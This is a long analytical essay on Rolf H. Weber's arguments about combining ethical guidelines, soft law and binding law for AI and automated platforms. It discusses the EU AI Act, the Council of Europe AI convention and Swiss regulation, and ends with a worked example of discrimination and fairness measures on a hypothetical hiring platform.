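# Rolf H. Weber on ethical principles and binding law for algorithmic systems

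## What Weber asks, and why he thinks ethics and law need each other

Rolf H. Weber is a legal scholar who writes about the regulation of the internet, finance and technology. According to the author note in an article by Weber and Henseler, he is emeritus professor of business law at the University of Zurich, co-heads its Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law, and practises as a lawyer. Much of his work concerns internet governance, the question of who sets the rules for a network that no single state controls.

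In the late 2010s professional associations, companies and governments published dozens of ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), which stated the values that AI systems should respect. The guidelines were not legally binding, and lawyers had to decide how to treat them. Weber's fullest answer is "Socio-Ethical Values and Legal Rules on Automated Platforms". It first appeared in Berlin in November 2019 at the UN Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society, and then in volume 36 of the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2020. The quotations from Weber below come from the unedited forum version, which is free to read in Belli and Zingales's collection *Platform Values* (2019). An automated platform, in Weber's sense, is an online service, such as a search engine, on which algorithms rather than people rank, match, admit or exclude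 users.

### The vocabulary

Weber (2016) had explained what he means by ethics a few years earlier in *Ethics in the internet environment*, a paper on the moral side of internet regulation reprinted in the Global Commission on Internet Governance (GCIG) volume *Designing Digital Freedom*. He describes ethics as concerned with right and wrong conduct, and as an academic discipline that evaluates moral claims from a transparent and unbiased standpoint. He distinguishes descriptive ethics, which records the morals people actually practise, from normative ethics, which frames norms for action, and meta-ethics, which examines the methods of both. He then names seven values for the information society: justice, freedom, care and compassion, participation, sharing, sustainability and responsibility. He adds that responsibility should match a person's power and capability, which implies greater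 responsibility for large platforms.

Hard law means binding rules that a legislature makes or that states agree by treaty, and that courts or authorities can enforce. Soft law means rules, guidelines or standards that public or private bodies issue without the formal steps that would make them binding. Under co-regulation, the people the rules govern write them, but within a framework that the state sets, approves or backs. Weber says in the 2020 article that self-regulation must supplement government rules, and in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (2021) he again calls for combining hard and soft law.

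### Four questions, mostly one answer

Weber opens with four questions about platforms that run on AI:

1. Are AI processes compatible with human rights, non-discrimination and similar fundamental principles?
2. Does automated decision-making rest on a sufficient legal basis, at least in matters of governance?
3. Does it meet the requirements of data protection law?
4. Who monitors whether platforms act responsibly towards society, and who is liable when an algorithm fails?

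Weber mainly discusses human rights and non-discrimination. He leaves data protection to the long debate over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU provision on automated decisions, and legal basis and liability to the literature on administrative law and tort. That is a lot to leave out, since how far a value protects anybody depends a good deal on who is liable when a platform ignores it. He returns to accountability later in the article but calls liability an open issue.

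### The guidelines he starts from

Weber starts with a statement of seven principles, which the US arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, updated in May 2017. The principles are awareness of possible bias, ways to question a decision and obtain redress, institutional responsibility for what algorithms decide, explanations, a description of where data came from, records that make audits possible, and regular testing. Weber adds a similar set from the IEEE, the engineers' association, which includes human rights and well-being. Nearly all the ACM principles are procedural, so a developer could follow every one and still not know how much bias is too much.

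The other starting point is European. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members by the count of Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines for "Trustworthy AI", which has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines rest on four principles, which Sartor (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, explains roughly like this:

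- **Respect for human autonomy:** people keep full control over themselves when they deal with AI, and systems do not coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm:** systems are safe and secure, and they protect human dignity as well as mental and physical integrity.
- **Fairness:** benefits and costs fall justly and without unfair bias, and people can contest a decision and seek redress.
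- **Explicability:** operators are open about what a system can do and what it is for, and they can explain its decisions to the people it affects.

From these the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety, including resilience to attack; privacy and data governance; transparency, including traceability; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability, including audits and redress.

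Weber concedes that principles of this kind are hard to implement when they contradict each other. Sartor gives a good example in the use of AI to identify and track people with a contagious disease, where privacy conflicts with public health. The guidelines include both values but leave others to decide how to weigh them.

### Law gives certainty, if it keeps its authority

Weber begins his case for joining ethics and law with the functions of law. Legal norms set out what behaviour people expect of each other, which makes those expectations stable. Rules and institutions let people deal with each other in an orderly way and settle disputes. Because officials must use their discretion within the rules, people can also predict roughly how the state will treat them.

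Weber partly shares the doubt about whether law can keep up with algorithmic systems. The owner of an automated platform often dominates its market and can collect what economists call a rent, an extra return that comes only from its market position. He notes that competition law can address this, but usually only after a delay.

Glass (2020) raises a more serious worry in *An Outline on the Legal Enforceability of «Ethical» AI Principles*. Constitutions give law the authority to decide how to weigh the interests of individuals against those of society. Glass cites scholars who think law may lose this authority in the medium to long term, and he sees a possible sign of this in the growing number of regulatory programmes that states and private bodies label "ethical". If that is right, guidelines would be replacing law in this role rather than complementing it.

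The number of guidelines is weak evidence for this, since anyone can publish one. Courts deferring to them would be much stronger evidence, and there is a precedent in medicine. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion, even a minority one, accepts what the doctor did. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, recount that the legal scholars Charles Foster and José Miola attacked this deference as an "abdication of responsibility" by the law. So a profession's own standards can displace legal ones, but here the courts themselves handed over the authority. They have since taken some of it back, and the test no longer governs what doctors must tell patients about risks.

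Glass himself offers one of two further replies to his argument. He considers how to translate ethical standards into legal obligations, starting from the interests that both protect. Sartor, who offers the other, denies that AI operates in a legal vacuum, because data protection, consumer and competition law already apply to it. He thinks existing laws give adequate solutions in most cases. That may be too optimistic, given Weber's point about delay, but guidelines are at least not the only rules that apply to AI. Weber's premise still holds, though somebody should watch what the courts do.

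### Ethics reaches further than legal rights, and companies know it

Weber's next premise is that AI calls for considering values "exceeding a narrow perception of legal rights". The seven values in his 2016 paper suggest what he means. One of them is compassion, and nobody can sue a platform for lacking it. Sartor gives the more practical example of targeted advertising that is unethical but not aggressive or misleading enough to break consumer law, so only an ethical standard applies to it.

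Delacroix and Wagner, writing in the same journal a year after Weber, argue that companies rush to fill this gap before regulators can. They say the real purpose of corporate ethics boards and guidelines is "political, not ethical", namely to prevent legal regulation or at least reduce it. They also think ethical debate distracts the public. People ponder variants of the trolley problem, the philosopher's puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, instead of asking why Uber is allowed to run poorly developed self-driving cars on public roads. Molavi Vasse’i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, had already criticized the EU guidelines on similar grounds, calling them a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement.

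Delacroix and Wagner's complaint about the content of the EU guidelines is more specific. The draft of December 2018 turned fundamental rights into five principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". They argue that simplifying human dignity or freedom of expression in this way removes most of the legal meaning. They see the same danger in the four principles of the final version, because short abstract rules appeal to people who want to write constraints into software. This objection applies directly to Weber, who ends his article by saying that platforms' standard terms have to meet those same four principles.

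The best reply comes from the critics themselves, Delacroix and Wagner, who do not want less ethics. They call ethics the "critical best friend" of legal regulation and reject the idea that the two compete, since legal rules also need questioning. Their model is British healthcare. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, mainly told them what kinds of misbehaviour could end their registration. It then began to describe good practice. Tribunals that review the prolonged detention of psychiatric patients must include lay members, so doctors' judgement counts but is also examined.

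This arrangement requires professional bodies to let outsiders help write the standards. The standards have to be specific enough that a breach is recognisable, and members who breach them have to face consequences, up to expulsion. All of this depends on robust top-down law. The ACM, one of the bodies whose principles Weber starts from, does badly against these requirements. Its code treats violations as inconsistent with membership, but Delacroix and Wagner could not establish whether a violator would have to leave.

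Quebec tried to provide such means through legislation. In June 2019, the province's justice minister proposed Bill 29 to extend engineers' licensing to computing. A coalition that included Microsoft lobbied against it. Delacroix and Wagner like the idea but agree that the bill went too far, since almost any computing system could have needed a licence. They would start with a few high-risk uses, such as data-intensive tools for election campaigns.

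Weber can accept this whole reply, and it rescues his premise. It also reveals a gap in his article, which recommends ethics committees and self-regulatory standards but says very little about sanctions for those who ignore them.

### Can neither replace the other?

Weber's central claim is that ethics and law are both necessary, but "neither is sufficient and neither can substitute the other". He takes this from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's 2019 article on the EU guidelines and adds little argument of his own beyond remarking that the two disciplines can inspire each other.

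Sartor argues that ethics cannot replace law, since an ethical norm is not legally binding just because it is well justified. But a state that legally enforced every ethical duty would constantly interfere with people's autonomy and, because people disagree about ethics, provoke endless conflict. He applies this to hate speech. Platforms may have an ethical duty to use effective means against all of it, but a legal duty that broad, with heavy penalties, would endanger free speech. He would therefore limit the legal duty to extreme and unambiguous cases likely to cause serious harm, and handle the rest through dialogue and recommendations.

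This gives a way to decide, case by case, which of AI's challenges society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules with democratic legitimacy. Nemitz (2018) had made that the key issue in *Constitutional Democracy & Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but Weber's thesis, even if fully accepted, does not show how to sort them.

A further conceptual problem is that the line between ethics and law depends on how soft law is defined. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, tested 41 AI guidelines against legal scholars' definitions, which he broke into three parts: whether a norm is binding, who issued it, and what legally relevant effects it has. None of the 41 is binding. On the traditional view, only states and intergovernmental organisations can make soft law, which excludes texts from companies and professional associations. Rochel gave companies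 and civil society groups a zero on both of the strictly legal effects he scored: making commitments that other parties may rely on in good faith, and providing evidence of an emerging international custom. On a wider view, a text can count as soft law if it guides the interpretation of existing law or prepares the political debate about new law. All 41 then have some claim to count, because their issuers all offer interpretative guidance.

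Weber treats the ACM principles and the EU guidelines as the same kind of material. Under the narrow definition of soft law, the ACM list is only advice. The case for counting the EU guidelines as soft law is stronger. Rochel found that only in the EU did it really help to think of soft law as a norm on its way to becoming hard law, and the binding EU AI Act came after the guidelines.

One might object that the wide definition makes everything soft law and removes the legal element. Rochel anticipates this, and suggests asking which feature of a guideline counts as soft law, and under which definition. This partly supports Weber's claim that "neither can substitute the other", since a text with no legal effects clearly can't stand in for law. But when judges interpret an old statute in light of a new guideline, ethics already operates within the law, which Sartor allows as long as the judges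 keep the connection to legal sources. Whether one can substitute for the other then looks more like a matter of degree than Weber's wording suggests.

### Trust, and a question mark

Weber concludes from these premises that people should develop ethical and legal rules for AI together to build trust. In his account, a platform writes ethical principles into its standards and terms of service, users come to rely on them, and this reliance builds confidence. The platform's reputation improves and it attracts more users, which gives the operator a commercial reason to behave well.

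This works only if users can tell compliance from advertising. Delacroix and Wagner report that Google set up an AI ethics board in 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after staff and the public criticised its membership and remit. It is mildly encouraging that announcing a board was not enough to win trust. But the critics knew who the board's members were, and they would have much less to go on if a ranking algorithm quietly disadvantaged some users.

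Weber seems unsure how close the relationship between ethics and law can be. In his abstract, he writes that the right regulatory tools lead to a "symbiotic relationship" between the two. But the section meant to support this claim is titled as a question, "Symbiotic Relationship between Ethics and Law?", and in it he calls the relationship only "potentially" symbiotic and hopes to lay the foundation for it.

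Sartor argues that law and ethics should coordinate while staying in a "productive dialectical tension", and that human rights can link them because they are central to both. Weber is close to this view when he asks that the debate on AI ethics include human rights. The important disagreement is with Delacroix and Wagner, who saw rights lose their legal meaning when they were brought into ethics in this way. Neither Weber's nor Sartor's position requires that loss, as long as people can still go to court over a right that appears in a guideline.

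## When non-binding rules are enough

Even if ethics and law need each other, a legislator must decide which problems it can leave to voluntary rules. Weber worked on this question, mainly in financial regulation, long before companies published AI guidelines. *Overcoming the Hard Law/Soft Law Dichotomy in Times of (Financial) Crises* (Weber, 2012) sets out the test he later applied to AI.

### A test from financial regulation

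International trade and monetary affairs rest on treaties, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) administer. International finance has no comparable treaty, and national supervisors instead agree on standards and best practices in bodies of uncertain legal status, such as the Financial Stability Board. Weber thinks they do so partly because treaties are slow to negotiate and amend. When he wrote, the WTO's Doha round of negotiations had almost stopped. The IMF's members had needed five years to amend its articles after the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1973.

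Weber considers non-binding rules enough when soft law is more efficient than hard law and people are more likely to comply with it. In that case, governments step in only if the participants cannot find suitable solutions themselves. But a state may also decide that some basic rules are too important to leave to private actors, and support the private rules with its own framework. This is called co-regulation. Weber repeats much of this for AI in his 2021 article.

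The test is imprecise because both conditions compare soft law with a hard law that often doesn't exist yet, and Weber does not explain how to measure either condition. The result also depends on whose efficiency counts. Suppose lenders all adopt a cheap way to check their credit-scoring algorithms for errors. The rule passes both conditions even if it misses the errors that hurt rejected applicants, who had no part in writing it. Weber partly addresses this problem, since he also wants soft law to fit into a legal framework that is non-discriminatory and socially acceptable. This amounts to a third condition, and the most demanding one, because the lenders can't be the judges of whether they meet it.

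### Benefits and risks

Weber's case for soft law is mostly practical. The people who write the rules know the technology and can update the rules as it changes. They are likely to accept rules they have negotiated among themselves, and they keep consulting each other afterwards. Reaching agreement is cheaper than legislation and often faster. Private rules are not tied to any state's territory, so they can apply worldwide, at least in principle.

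He is candid about the costs. The drafting process isn't always open and may leave out groups whom the rules affect. Some participants pay to develop and monitor a code while others simply profit from it, the free-rider problem. No parliament has voted on the rules, which weakens their democratic legitimacy, and a company that breaks them may face no sanction. In 2021 Weber put the contrast with hard law into a short table:

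| Hard law | Soft law |
|---|---|
| Legitimised | Partly legitimised |
| Top-down bodies | Bottom-up bodies |
| Stable, inflexible | Adaptable, flexible |
| Enforceable | Partly enforceable |

Arrows between the columns show soft law moving towards hard law, and Weber expects this to continue. The EU AI Act is a good later example. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. This is evidence that guidelines can serve as a basis for legislation, but not that they would have been enough on their own, and the EU legislators evidently thought they weren't.

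The global reach of non-binding rules is also less of an advantage than it seems, because binding law can cross borders if the market behind it is large enough. Müller (2022), in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, explains that the Commission's draft of the AI Act covered providers anywhere in the world if people used their systems, or the systems' output, inside the EU. She expected this to catch a considerable share of Swiss AI providers.

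### What makes people obey

If courts cannot enforce a code, people need another reason to follow it. Weber thinks much depends on how well organised the market is. If participants treat a standard as the benchmark for their own behaviour, it can gradually become an institution. Much of their reason to comply comes from concern for their reputation and the threat of retaliation. Reputation also constrains standard-setters, since a body that openly favours its own members loses legitimacy.

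Reputation only works if others can see what a firm does. Weber therefore asks for transparency about how decisions are made, what the rules contain and who is accountable. He also wants a mechanism for settling disputes, because it improves the standing of soft law and because a breach must be established before anyone can impose sanctions. In 2012 he found no suitable forum for complaints in the financial markets and suggested considering a new one.

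Weber's evidence on disputes does not quite show that soft law can work without a treaty, because it comes from the WTO and the IMF, which are his own examples of hard law. He observes that WTO members comply better with the rules because other members can start proceedings against them, and that a country that breaks its commitments to the IMF risks not getting its next loan. These cases show that procedures and money make states comply.

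In the abstract of the 2012 article, Weber concedes that soft law was not enough to prevent the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, though he doubts that hard law alone would repair the weaknesses. The crisis was not a clean test of soft law, because banks also had to follow a great deal of binding national law. But finance was a favourable case for soft law, since the supervisors who agreed on the international standards had real powers over banks at home, and banks depend on their reputation. If soft law fell short there, it needs a better argument for algorithmic systems, where those who write it often have no such powers.

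### Do AI developers and platforms meet the conditions?

The few companies that develop the most capable models could organise themselves fairly easily, but the employers, lenders and public authorities that use AI to make decisions about people are far more numerous and have no common association. There is also no single benchmark, so a company can choose an AI declaration that it already satisfies. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an article on how Switzerland should regulate AI, Weber (2022) puts the number of such declarations by institutions and associations at more than 150.

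Reputation is a weaker constraint for algorithmic systems than in banking. Müller, who leads the policy team at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, writes that the public typically knows little about how these systems work or about who uses them, where and for what purpose. An applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm sorted the applications cannot complain about it or warn others. Weber said in 2020 that many platforms dominate their markets, and where one does, even well-informed users may have no alternative.

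Dispute settlement is also patchy. Meta has an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions to remove or keep content, but it covers only one company and one kind of decision. People who think an employer has ignored the OECD's AI principles have no comparable body to complain to.

Under Weber's conditions, soft law alone should rarely be enough when an algorithm makes decisions about individuals. It seems better suited to technical questions on which companies share an interest. Weber's 2022 example is IT security, where the International Organization for Standardization and Swiss associations have already developed standards. A company that ignores a security standard harms itself and its business customers, who are likely to notice and can go elsewhere, which is leverage that a rejected job applicant lacks.

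### The verdict on the draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed many duties on providers of high-risk systems but few on providers of most other systems. Weber published his assessment that September.

Weber liked that the proposed AI Regulation would apply directly in every member state, which avoids a patchwork of national laws. He also liked its regulatory sandboxes, which he knew from financial regulation and which let companies test new technology in a controlled environment for a limited time. But he thought that a purely risk-based approach leads to over-regulation, "as the length of the proposed AI Regulation clearly shows". In his view, the Commission should have examined alternatives, such as a model based on individual rights,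 one based on damages, or a cost-benefit analysis that looks for the party able to avoid harm at the lowest cost. He also worried that bans would stay in place after better technology had reduced the risk.

Weber objected mainly to the Commission's regulatory model. Providers of systems that were not high-risk could draw up voluntary codes of conduct, but following a code would not release them from any general legal duty. Weber contrasted this with codes under the GDPR and asked whether the Commission should limit co-regulation and self-regulation so tightly. He feared that private actors would have little room to innovate and wrote that soft law often appears more suitable.

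The draft act's length is weak evidence of over-regulation, since it placed few duties on most companies by leaving minimal-risk systems outside its requirements. The complaint that codes would not release companies from legal duties is also weak, because where the draft imposed hardly any duties, there was little to release them from. A code that did suspend legal duties would let companies partly choose their own law, which is hard to defend if, as Weber says, not every affected group takes part in writing such codes.

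The draft also contained more co-regulation than he allowed for. Müller explains that the Commission could ask standards organisations to write technical standards for high-risk systems, and providers who followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. Most providers would check their own compliance, with outside certifiers involved only for biometric identification. This fits Weber's definition of co-regulation, in which private bodies fill in the details of a public framework, but his assessment does not discuss these standards. Justo-Hanani's *Risk-based approach to EU AI Act* explicitly analyses the Act as co-regulation, with benefits and limits. One could reasonably object that the draft delegated too much to industry.

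Weber also praises a study that fits poorly with his preference for soft law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU that then had 47 member states, set up an expert committee on AI in 2019. The committee's feasibility study of December 2020 draws on a review of 116 documents on "ethical AI". Weber reports that the experts found such guidelines useful for influencing public decisions and steering AI towards the social good, but concluded that they cannot replace mandatory governance. The experts saw no legal vacuum, but they found gaps in substantive and procedural law that they wanted states to fill.

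Weber calls the study excellent and emphasises that it considers hard and soft law together. That fairly describes its policy options, which included a binding convention and non-binding instruments for particular sectors. The narrower finding on the 116 documents is harder to reconcile with his view, because it rules out guidelines as a replacement for law in the very area where he thinks soft law is often the better choice.

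### Can co-regulation resolve the tension?

In his 2020 article on platforms, Weber said that further regulatory intervention seems unavoidable. A year later he warned against a dense statute and recommended soft law. In 2022 he again described concrete regulation as apparently unavoidable, and again rejected the EU draft as a model. He may not have changed his mind, since he could consistently think that guidelines are insufficient and that one particular law goes too far.

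Weber uses co-regulation to combine non-binding rules with binding law, and it partly works. The state intervenes, but people who know the technology still write much of the text. However, the term covers very different arrangements. In the 2022 article, Weber includes both official recognition of a private code and official monitoring of whether companies obey it. Monitoring might help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected, while recognition might change nothing for them.

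Weber also says that co-regulation corresponds to the multistakeholder model from internet governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and experts make rules together. These seem to me to be separate matters, because co-regulation concerns whether the state backs a rule, while the multistakeholder model concerns who helps write it. If a state enforced a code that only the industry had written, that would fix the weak enforcement, but the excluded groups would still have no part in writing the rules.

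In his 2022 article, Weber prefers vertical rules, made for one sector, to horizontal ones that cover every use of AI, because hospitals and carmakers have different needs. His model is Switzerland's law on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. Liechtenstein had passed a comprehensive blockchain act, but the Swiss government proposed only the necessary changes to existing statutes, and parliament passed them unanimously. Weber would also amend existing statutes for AI, with a technology-neutral framework act as an "umbrella" over the amendments and room for soft law beneath it.

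Weber makes two possible exceptions, for discrimination by private companies and for IT security, where he thinks comprehensive horizontal rules may be necessary. His general test never specifies which basic rules he would not leave to private actors, but the first exception gives a good indication. It also brings him closer to the EU's approach than his criticism of the draft suggests.

### The AI Act after 2021

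The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, keeping its risk-based design and adding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's 2021 draft ran to more than a hundred pages but did not cover these models, which soon became the most important kind of AI. The omission counts in Weber's favor, since he had doubted from the start that the draft's definition of AI would prove technology-neutral.

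For general-purpose AI models, EU legislators chose something close to what Weber had asked for. The AI Act states the duties, and a code of practice describes how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers who follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

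Refusing a purely voluntary code would have freed Meta from the obligations. Because the state backs this code, Meta still has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it fulfils them. Experts rather than the companies wrote the text, so the arrangement is not pure co-regulation. That is arguably an improvement on Weber's version, because it answers part of his worry about closed drafting.

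The European standards organisations did not finish the technical standards for high-risk systems on time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The missing standards were a main reason. Weber counts speed among the advantages of private rule-making, but in this case private standard-setting held up the binding law. The legislators' timetable may have been unrealistic, but either way companies were left waiting for guidance.

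### The Council of Europe convention

The feasibility study led to negotiations on a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. In 2022 Weber had welcomed the idea of such a convention because it would leave states considerable freedom. A year earlier he had written that multilateral treaties, the traditional way to make international rules, do not suit AI.

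Events so far support the second remark. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) still listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified it. Wahl writes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

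The freedom that Weber liked has a drawback for people who deal mainly with private platforms, because their protection will depend heavily on national law even after the convention enters into force. States must address the risks from private companies, but they may decide whether to apply the convention's own principles to these companies or take other suitable measures. According to Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the principles to private actors, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has announced "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

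### Switzerland's choice

Switzerland comes closest to testing Weber's preferred approach. According to Law & Tech Lab's *Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2026), the Swiss government decided on 12 February 2025 to work towards ratifying the convention and to adapt Swiss law sector by sector, but not to adopt the EU AI Act as it stands, at least for now. BAKOM, the federal communications office, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government wants to combine binding and non-binding measures, with a plan for the non-binding ones due by the end of 2026. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* (2026), Thouvenin approves of the decision not to regulate AI as a technology.

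This is close to what Weber had recommended in 2022. In *Special Issue*, an editorial for the law journal *Jusletter IT*, Weber (2024) repeated that Switzerland needs no comprehensive AI law, only specific amendments, most of them vertical. The resemblance does not show that he influenced the government, because Thouvenin and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in 2021, and the approach also follows the country's earlier treatment of blockchains.

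Even in Switzerland, non-binding rules are not enough on their own. The Swiss justice office, the Bundesamt für Justiz, found that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI but that ratifying the convention would require changing that law. On 28 October 2026, the government reported on its progress. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), binding measures are in preparation, and guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement them. The public consultation on the binding measures, planned for the end of 2026, will now start in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that members of parliament from every political group called for stricter regulation ahead of an AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

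In the 2024 editorial, Weber said that Switzerland's "rather leisurely pace" need not be a disadvantage, because the country can learn from others. He had also acknowledged in 2022 that the EU regulation would help protect people in Switzerland when EU companies use AI in their goods and services. Switzerland can therefore wait partly because its neighbours have enacted the dense law he criticises, a kind of reliance on others that he calls free riding in his work on soft law. Swiss experience is therefore a poor guide for a country without such neighbours.

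## Turning fairness and transparency into legal rules

A legal rule on fairness or transparency has to specify who owes the duty and to whom, what conduct it requires, how a person can prove a breach, and what follows from a breach. The guidelines Weber starts from leave nearly all of this open. He makes proposals for both values, and his transparency proposals are closer to workable law.

### Fairness as non-discrimination

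Most constitutions ban discrimination, but they usually don't mention fairness. In 2021 Weber therefore suggested interpreting discrimination broadly enough to include fairness. The ban covers both direct discrimination, such as an employer refusing to hire women, and indirect discrimination, where a criterion that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Indirect discrimination is the bigger problem with algorithms, because a system that isn't given an applicant's sex can still use information that correlates with it.

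Weber conflates indirect discrimination with discrimination by association, where people are worse off merely because of a link to a protected group. For example, an advertising system might treat everyone who reads certain websites as a member of an ethnic minority. Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a survey of Swiss law on which Weber relies heavily.

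The survey is also more cautious about fairness. Computer scientists mostly equate fairness with the absence of bias, while moral philosophers use the word more widely, and neither term has a clear legal meaning. People expect AI to be fair, unbiased and non-discriminatory, but Braun Binder and colleagues think that lawyers can apply only the last of these standards. The passage partly supports the broad reading for which Weber cites it, since Braun Binder and colleagues add that non-discrimination law can deal with many technical faults, such as incomplete training data, provided that the output has a discriminatory effect.

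In their Airbnb example, an American sex worker had booked accommodation in New York for a private trip with her partner, and Airbnb then excluded her from the platform. It used software that searched people's public traces online to judge whether they were trustworthy. Many people would call this unfair, but it is legally discrimination only if her occupation falls under a protected characteristic. The Swiss constitution lists social position and way of life, so a lawyer could try to argue that it does, but the constitution doesn't bind Airbnb.

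### Rights against private companies

Constitutional rights developed as limits on the state, and private parties are normally free to choose whom they deal with. Weber explains that people can in principle invoke the constitutional ban only against a state that uses an algorithm. The exception is a legal order that gives such rights "horizontal effect", meaning they also apply between private parties.

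Legislators have filled part of the gap with statutes against discrimination based on sex, race or ethnic origin in employment, social support and insurance. Switzerland has less such legislation than the EU. Braun Binder and colleagues list the Swiss acts on gender equality and disability, a criminal provision, and some situations covered by treaties with the EU.

One of Weber's two proposals is that the right to non-discrimination should include a duty to analyse and reduce the risk of unjust bias throughout a system's life, an idea he takes from the Council of Europe's feasibility study. The advantage is that developers would have to look for bias before anyone complains. But Weber doesn't say who would check their work or how much bias may remain. He also derives the duty from a right that he says usually doesn't bind companies, so imposing it on them would require a statute or a bold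 court ruling.

His other proposal is to use personality rights, which protect dignity and self-determination. They are part of private law, so they do apply to companies. Braun Binder and colleagues explain how this could work under Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code. Without new legislation, courts would treat discrimination based on a protected characteristic as a violation of personality. Only serious violations count, and a company could defend itself by showing an objective reason for the unequal treatment.

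This is a sensible use of existing law, but it leaves enforcement entirely to the person who was wronged. A single rejection by a ranking algorithm may seem too minor to count as a violation, even if the same algorithm rejects thousands of people.

Braun Binder and colleagues thought that Swiss law could develop "organically", without necessarily involving the legislator. By his 2022 article, Weber had come to doubt that this would be enough for discrimination. Discrimination is one of his exceptions to sector-by-sector regulation, since amending many separate acts would hardly be practical. The general statute he envisages would cover the public administration and reach private companies further than today's law does. This is the better view because it settles who owes the duty, which he had left to the courts in his 2021 article.

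A right that clearly applies may still offer little protection, though. The Austrian employment service, a public body, had a system that estimated job seekers' chances on the labour market, and one of its models gave women and people with disabilities lower chances. A 2020 study found no mechanism in the system to prevent bias. According to Braun Binder and colleagues, the legal dispute that followed was mainly about whether the service had a sufficient legal basis for processing the data.

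### An invented hiring platform

Suppose a hiring platform marks applicants down for career gaps. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply for similar jobs, it shortlists 60 men and 30 women. This hypothetical case resembles a reported one. According to AlgorithmWatch, Amazon is said to have developed recruiting software that filtered out women's CVs during testing, and attempts to correct it failed.

Under the EU expert group's guidelines, the platform should avoid unfair bias and let people contest its decisions. Under the OECD principles, developers should also respect equality throughout a system's life. A conscientious operator would test the system, notice the difference and investigate it. But neither text specifies whether a difference of 60 against 30 is too large.

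EU law on equal treatment at work is more specific. A court would first identify the neutral criterion, here the career gaps, and ask whether it puts women at a particular disadvantage. In this case, women are half as likely as men to be shortlisted. US agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, whereas EU law has no fixed threshold. The totals don't establish that the career gaps caused the difference, so an expert might run the same applications again without that criterion. If many more women were then shortlisted, that would be strong evidence that the criterion was the cause.

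The employer could still justify the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. It might argue that the job requires recent experience. An applicant could answer that a short skills test would measure this better and exclude fewer women.

Proving discrimination is harder than applying the legal test for it. In the EU, applicants only have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and then the employer must disprove it. But applicants see only their own rejection, not the figures for 200 people. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else and why, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. Swiss applicants are worse off because the easier standard of proof in the Gender Equality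 Act doesn't extend to hiring, and the act caps compensation for a discriminatory rejection at three months' pay.

There is also no agreement on which measure of fairness applies. One common measure, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. With 90 places, the platform would have to shortlist 45 men and 45 women. Another, equal opportunity, looks only at suitable applicants and requires the platform to shortlist the same share of them in each group. The platform fails the first measure, but whether it fails the second depends on how many applicants were suitable:

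| Assumption | Suitable men | Of these, shortlisted | Suitable women | Of these, shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More men are suitable | 64 | 48 (75%) | 32 | 24 (75%) |
| Equal numbers are suitable | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |

If more men than women are suitable, the platform looks fair by two measures, because it finds suitable men and women at the same rate and 80% of the people it shortlists in each group are suitable. But it also shortlists 12 of the 36 unsuitable men (33%) and only 6 of the 68 unsuitable women (9%). Better programming can't remove this conflict entirely, because a system that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three rates when the share of suitable people differs between two groups. If equal numbers of men and women are suitable, the platform misses more than half of the suitable women.

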